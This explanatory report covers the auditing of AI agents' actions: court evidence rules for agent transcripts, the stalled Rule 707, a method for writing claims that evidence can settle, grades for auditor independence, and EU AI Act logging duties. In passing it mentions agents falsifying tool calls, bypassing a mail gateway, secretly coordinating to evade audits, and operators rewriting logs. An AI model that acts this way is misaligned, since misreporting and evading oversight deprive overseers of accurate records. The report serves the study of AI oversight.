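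A court therefore probably wouldn't exclude the line "all 48 tests pass" as hearsay merely because nobody can question the agent again. Other parts of the transcript may still be hearsay, such as a customer's message telling the agent that the invoices had been correct the day before, because a person made that statement. Under a separate rule, an opponent can use the company's own claims about its agent as evidence against the company, but the company usually can't use them to prove its own case.

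A party that offers machine output must authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims it is. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party describe the process that produced the output and show that it gives accurate results. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify this in writing instead of testifying. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) explains that AI output today usually has to satisfy only the rules on relevance and authentication, without a hearing on its reliability. If the billing log were certified, the other side could still argue that its contents are false.

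### The stalled Rule 707

The Advisory Committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to show that the output helps the court, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. At present, if the billing company asked an AI system why the invoices were wrong, and an employee who had only typed in the question presented the answer in court, the company might avoid the standards for experts.

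The committee's revised draft of May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The draft's explanatory note lists questions for the judge, including whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps or deletes, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. A party that relied on a withdrawn model would have trouble answering the questions about reproduction and access, although earlier validation tests might still help.

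The rule is not in force and may never be. In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the first version, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, and the public could comment until February 2026. The American Association for Justice objected that "machine-generated" evidence could include location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Another objection was that the rule was premature. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

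In May 2026, the committee decided to hear from technical and legal experts before sending the revised draft out for comment. At the October 15 hearing, the experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On November 3, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) said officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. Even if the committee revives the proposal, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

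The committee is also considering a rule for evidence fabricated by generative AI. A party alleging such fabrication would first have to produce evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The rule could apply to a transcript that a model invented, but a log that an employee edited by hand would remain under the ordinary rules. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 reported a dispute over a deepfake.

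### Writing a claim that evidence can settle

These rules determine whether a court will consider a record. An auditor also needs a rule for what the record proves, and should settle it before reading the record. Zhao adapts this step from ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial statements. Before accepting such an engagement, the practitioner checks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. Fixing the policy, scope, records and decision rule in advance serves the same purpose in an audit of an AI agent.

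In Zhao's email example, the auditable claim is narrower than the firm's statement that "a person approves every external email". It covers only the March emails with attachments, and one approval may cover a batch of documents. Even if an auditor finds the narrower claim supported, the firm can't say that a person approved every external email, because the audit left out those without attachments.

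One authenticated violation is enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that covers every email in scope. If the verdict is "undecidable", the auditor also names the missing record.

### One claim in five states of the evidence

Zhao constructed five situations to show how the verdict depends on the evidence. The agent controls neither the authorization server, which issues permissions, nor the mail gateway, which delivers the emails.

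| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | Agent's log, authorization server and mail gateway agree on one approved email | This email complied |
| C | A confirmation in the agent's chat window, a delivery to a press address, and no approval in the server's complete log | March claim contradicted |
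| D | No approval in the agent's log, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, while the gateway shows four from the same account | Fourth email undecidable |

In State A, the auditor knows what the agent could do but has no record of what it did. An approval step in the settings doesn't show that a person used it, or that every email passed through it.

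The matching records in State B settle the status of only one email. If the agent sent 200 such emails in March, the auditor would have to match the other 199 in the same way and have grounds to rule out a 201st that appears in no log.

The email in State C had a confirmation too, but only in the agent's own chat interface. That record shows that someone using the employee's account clicked a button. The policy requires the authorization server to grant permission for this recipient and this attachment, and the server's complete log contains no such permission. One such email contradicts the claim that every email complied, even if the other 199 did and half the logs for the rest of the month are missing.

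State D also has no surviving record of an approval, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its data, and an approval may have been lost with it. Zhao treats the lost log as a record-keeping failure, which the auditor should report separately from the verdict on the email.

In State E, the signature and hash chain are valid, but the gateway shows an email that is missing from the log. The agent may have sent it by another route, the logging software may have failed to record it, or a person may have used the same account. The firm could have avoided this doubt by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

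### Conditions that agents add

Financial auditors already test for missing entries and missing approvals. Zhao argues that agents make three conditions harder to meet:

1. **Coverage.** The auditor needs evidence that would reveal an unrecorded violation, such as the log of a gateway that every email has to pass through. An agent's log has no such counterpart unless somebody sets one up.
2. **Authorization.** The approval must cover the details that determine the action's effect, here the recipient and the attachment. Companies often have one person approve a payment and another make it, but an agent commonly records its own approvals.
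3. **Completeness.** The auditor has to test for missing entries separately, because signatures and hash chains protect only the entries that the log contains.

Zhao proves that a claim about every action can't be supported if any of these conditions fails. Meeting all three may still not be enough, for example if the agent can bypass the gateway.

The proofs assume that the agent and its operators may omit actions from their records but never invent any. Real agents don't always meet this assumption, as the falsified tool calls in the OpenAI transcripts show. State C depends on the assumption, because the gateway shows only that someone sent the email, and the agent's own entry shows that the agent did. If the agent could have invented that entry, the auditor would need the gateway to identify the sender, as in State E.

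The rule for contradiction is also stricter than the one financial auditors use, since they ignore errors too small to matter. Zhao deliberately leaves out such thresholds and sampling. If the firm had claimed that at least 99% of the emails complied, one violation in 200 would not contradict the claim, but the auditor would still need evidence of how many emails there were.

Even perfect records leave some questions open. An approval in the server's log doesn't show that the employee understood the email, and no log entry is enough to determine whether an attachment "discloses no identifying information". Zhao hasn't tested the method on real audits. To do so, researchers could plant known violations in complete records, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors reach the correct verdict.

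Claims about evaluations need similar care. Zhao's example is a benchmark for methods that detect agents with more permissions than their tasks need. One method had an overall F1 score of 0.654, but its scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the benchmark's six data sources. A rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601 overall. On one source, a rule that used only the order in which an agent's permissions were listed scored a perfect 1, so results on that source are weak evidence of the ability to detect excess permissions. A buyer who saw only the overall score would learn little about how the method might perform on their own agents.

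### Grading the auditor

Someone still has to check a well-defined claim, and that person may rely on an AI system with the same weaknesses as the audited one. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit on three scales, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could still falsify the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
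| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model family and version, tools and hosting | The agent |
| 1 | Another team in the same organization | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | An outside organization that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that fabricates records before anyone secures them |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component and no data path | Someone who breaks the protected hardware |

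The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants an undeserved good verdict needs to defeat only one of the three protections. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the audited company's model to read the agent's own reports, the audit gets 3 for control but 0 for the other two, so its overall grade is 0. If the company won't disclose which model and tools it uses, the auditor can get at most 1 for shared components.

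Under this scheme, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack would get a grade of at most 1. Wijk and colleagues came from outside organizations, but they used an OpenAI model to read logs that OpenAI controlled. If they read a passage themselves, the grade for shared components would improve, because a person doesn't share the model's parts, but the evidence would still get 1. A single grade also hides differences between findings. For example, the evidence that the attack happened is strong, but the evidence about the agents' motives is weaker.

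Shared components matter because two reviewers with the same blind spot will tend to miss the same faults. If each misses a fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss it is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5 this rises to 5.5%, and at a correlation of 1 the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Using models from different companies reduces the correlation but does not eliminate it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. Those judges rated generated text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

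### Where the 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would detect and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They chose the parameters behind this figure themselves and did not measure any real audit's performance.

The calculation concerns an internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. Suppose each agent misses 100 of 1,000 faults, and 90% of those misses have a cause that the two agents share. The second agent then misses the same 90 faults and catches an average of 9.9 of the other ten. If the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, it reports 5.9 of the 100 faults that the first agent missed. The 90% and 60% are assumptions. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied them over ranges they considered plausible, the share of missed faults that the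 team reported ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out any faults that the human team would find by itself.

The same model gives a detection rate of zero for two of the four kinds of fault: an operator rewriting the log and secret coordination between the two agents. Both zeros follow from a further assumption rather than from the 90% or the 60%. The assumption is that an auditor can detect these faults only if the records reveal tampering, which ordinary provider logs don't.

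The calculations also show a weakness of the weakest-link rule. An internal team with a different model and well-protected records gets an overall grade of 1, yet by these calculations it detects 51.6% of the faults that are hardest for it, while an audit with 2 on every scale detects only 45.8%. Nobody has calibrated the three scales against one another, so a 1 for control may be a less serious weakness than a 1 for evidence. Taking the lowest grade overstated the quality of an audit far less often than averaging the grades did, but multiplying them overstated it even less often. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the weakest-link rule because defeating one protection is enough to get an undeserved verdict, and because the lowest grade is easy to read and points to the weakest part of the audit. They want auditors to publish all three grades along with the overall one.

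### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some logging compulsory, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Three of its articles determine what an auditor can expect to find:

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it operates.
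- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise.
- Article 26 gives the deployer, the organization that uses the system, the same duty for logs under its own control. The deployer also has to monitor the system's operation.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. For AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028. An agent that repairs billing software would probably not count as high-risk, so these articles might not require its operator to keep any logs.

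Even where the duties apply, the law leaves gaps. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that it doesn't require logs to reveal tampering. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For other systems, it doesn't explicitly require the full input, the exact model version or the random seed, so an auditor may be unable to recompute a disputed answer. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. A rejected job applicant who complains after a year might find that the company has lawfully deleted the log.

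Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In late September 2026, an international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao found that the minimum log entry in a third document, a draft internet standard for managing agents' identities, includes the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log that met only this minimum couldn't settle the March claim.

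Guidance outside the EU has similar gaps. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's September 2026 toolkit for public-sector AI calls for logs but doesn't require that tampering with them be detectable. It also recommends testers who are independent of the project team but doesn't address whether they use the same model. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of independence covers only who controls the auditor.

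### What outsiders can check in developers' claims

Developers also publish claims about their models voluntarily, often without the evidence an auditor would need. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and asked whether an outsider could check each one using only the information released with it. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The most common obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the material needed to evaluate the claim.

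These obstacles closely match Zhao's requirements. An ambiguous claim has no fixed scope, and an incomplete procedure leaves the decision rule unspecified. Developers could fix both by writing more precisely, without giving anyone access to the model. Lack of access is harder to fix, because a developer may have reasons to keep its test questions or model private.

Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept. If the 61 claims were a random sample, the overall share that outsiders can check could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. The study measures whether outsiders can check a claim, not whether it is true, so many of the other 79% may well be true.

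In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule applied a different standard to 412 claims from 68 model descriptions on Hugging Face and 24 reports by the benchmark project HELM. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated. The percentage of well-supported claims isn't directly comparable with the percentage of verifiable claims, since a document can support a claim well without giving outsiders the means to check it.

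A law requiring more disclosure would not solve this problem by itself. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data. It recommends that when lawmakers require disclosures, they also create the means to verify them. Regulators would also need to specify which claims developers must make. If they judged developers only by the share of claims that outsiders can verify, a developer could improve its score by publishing fewer claims about safety.
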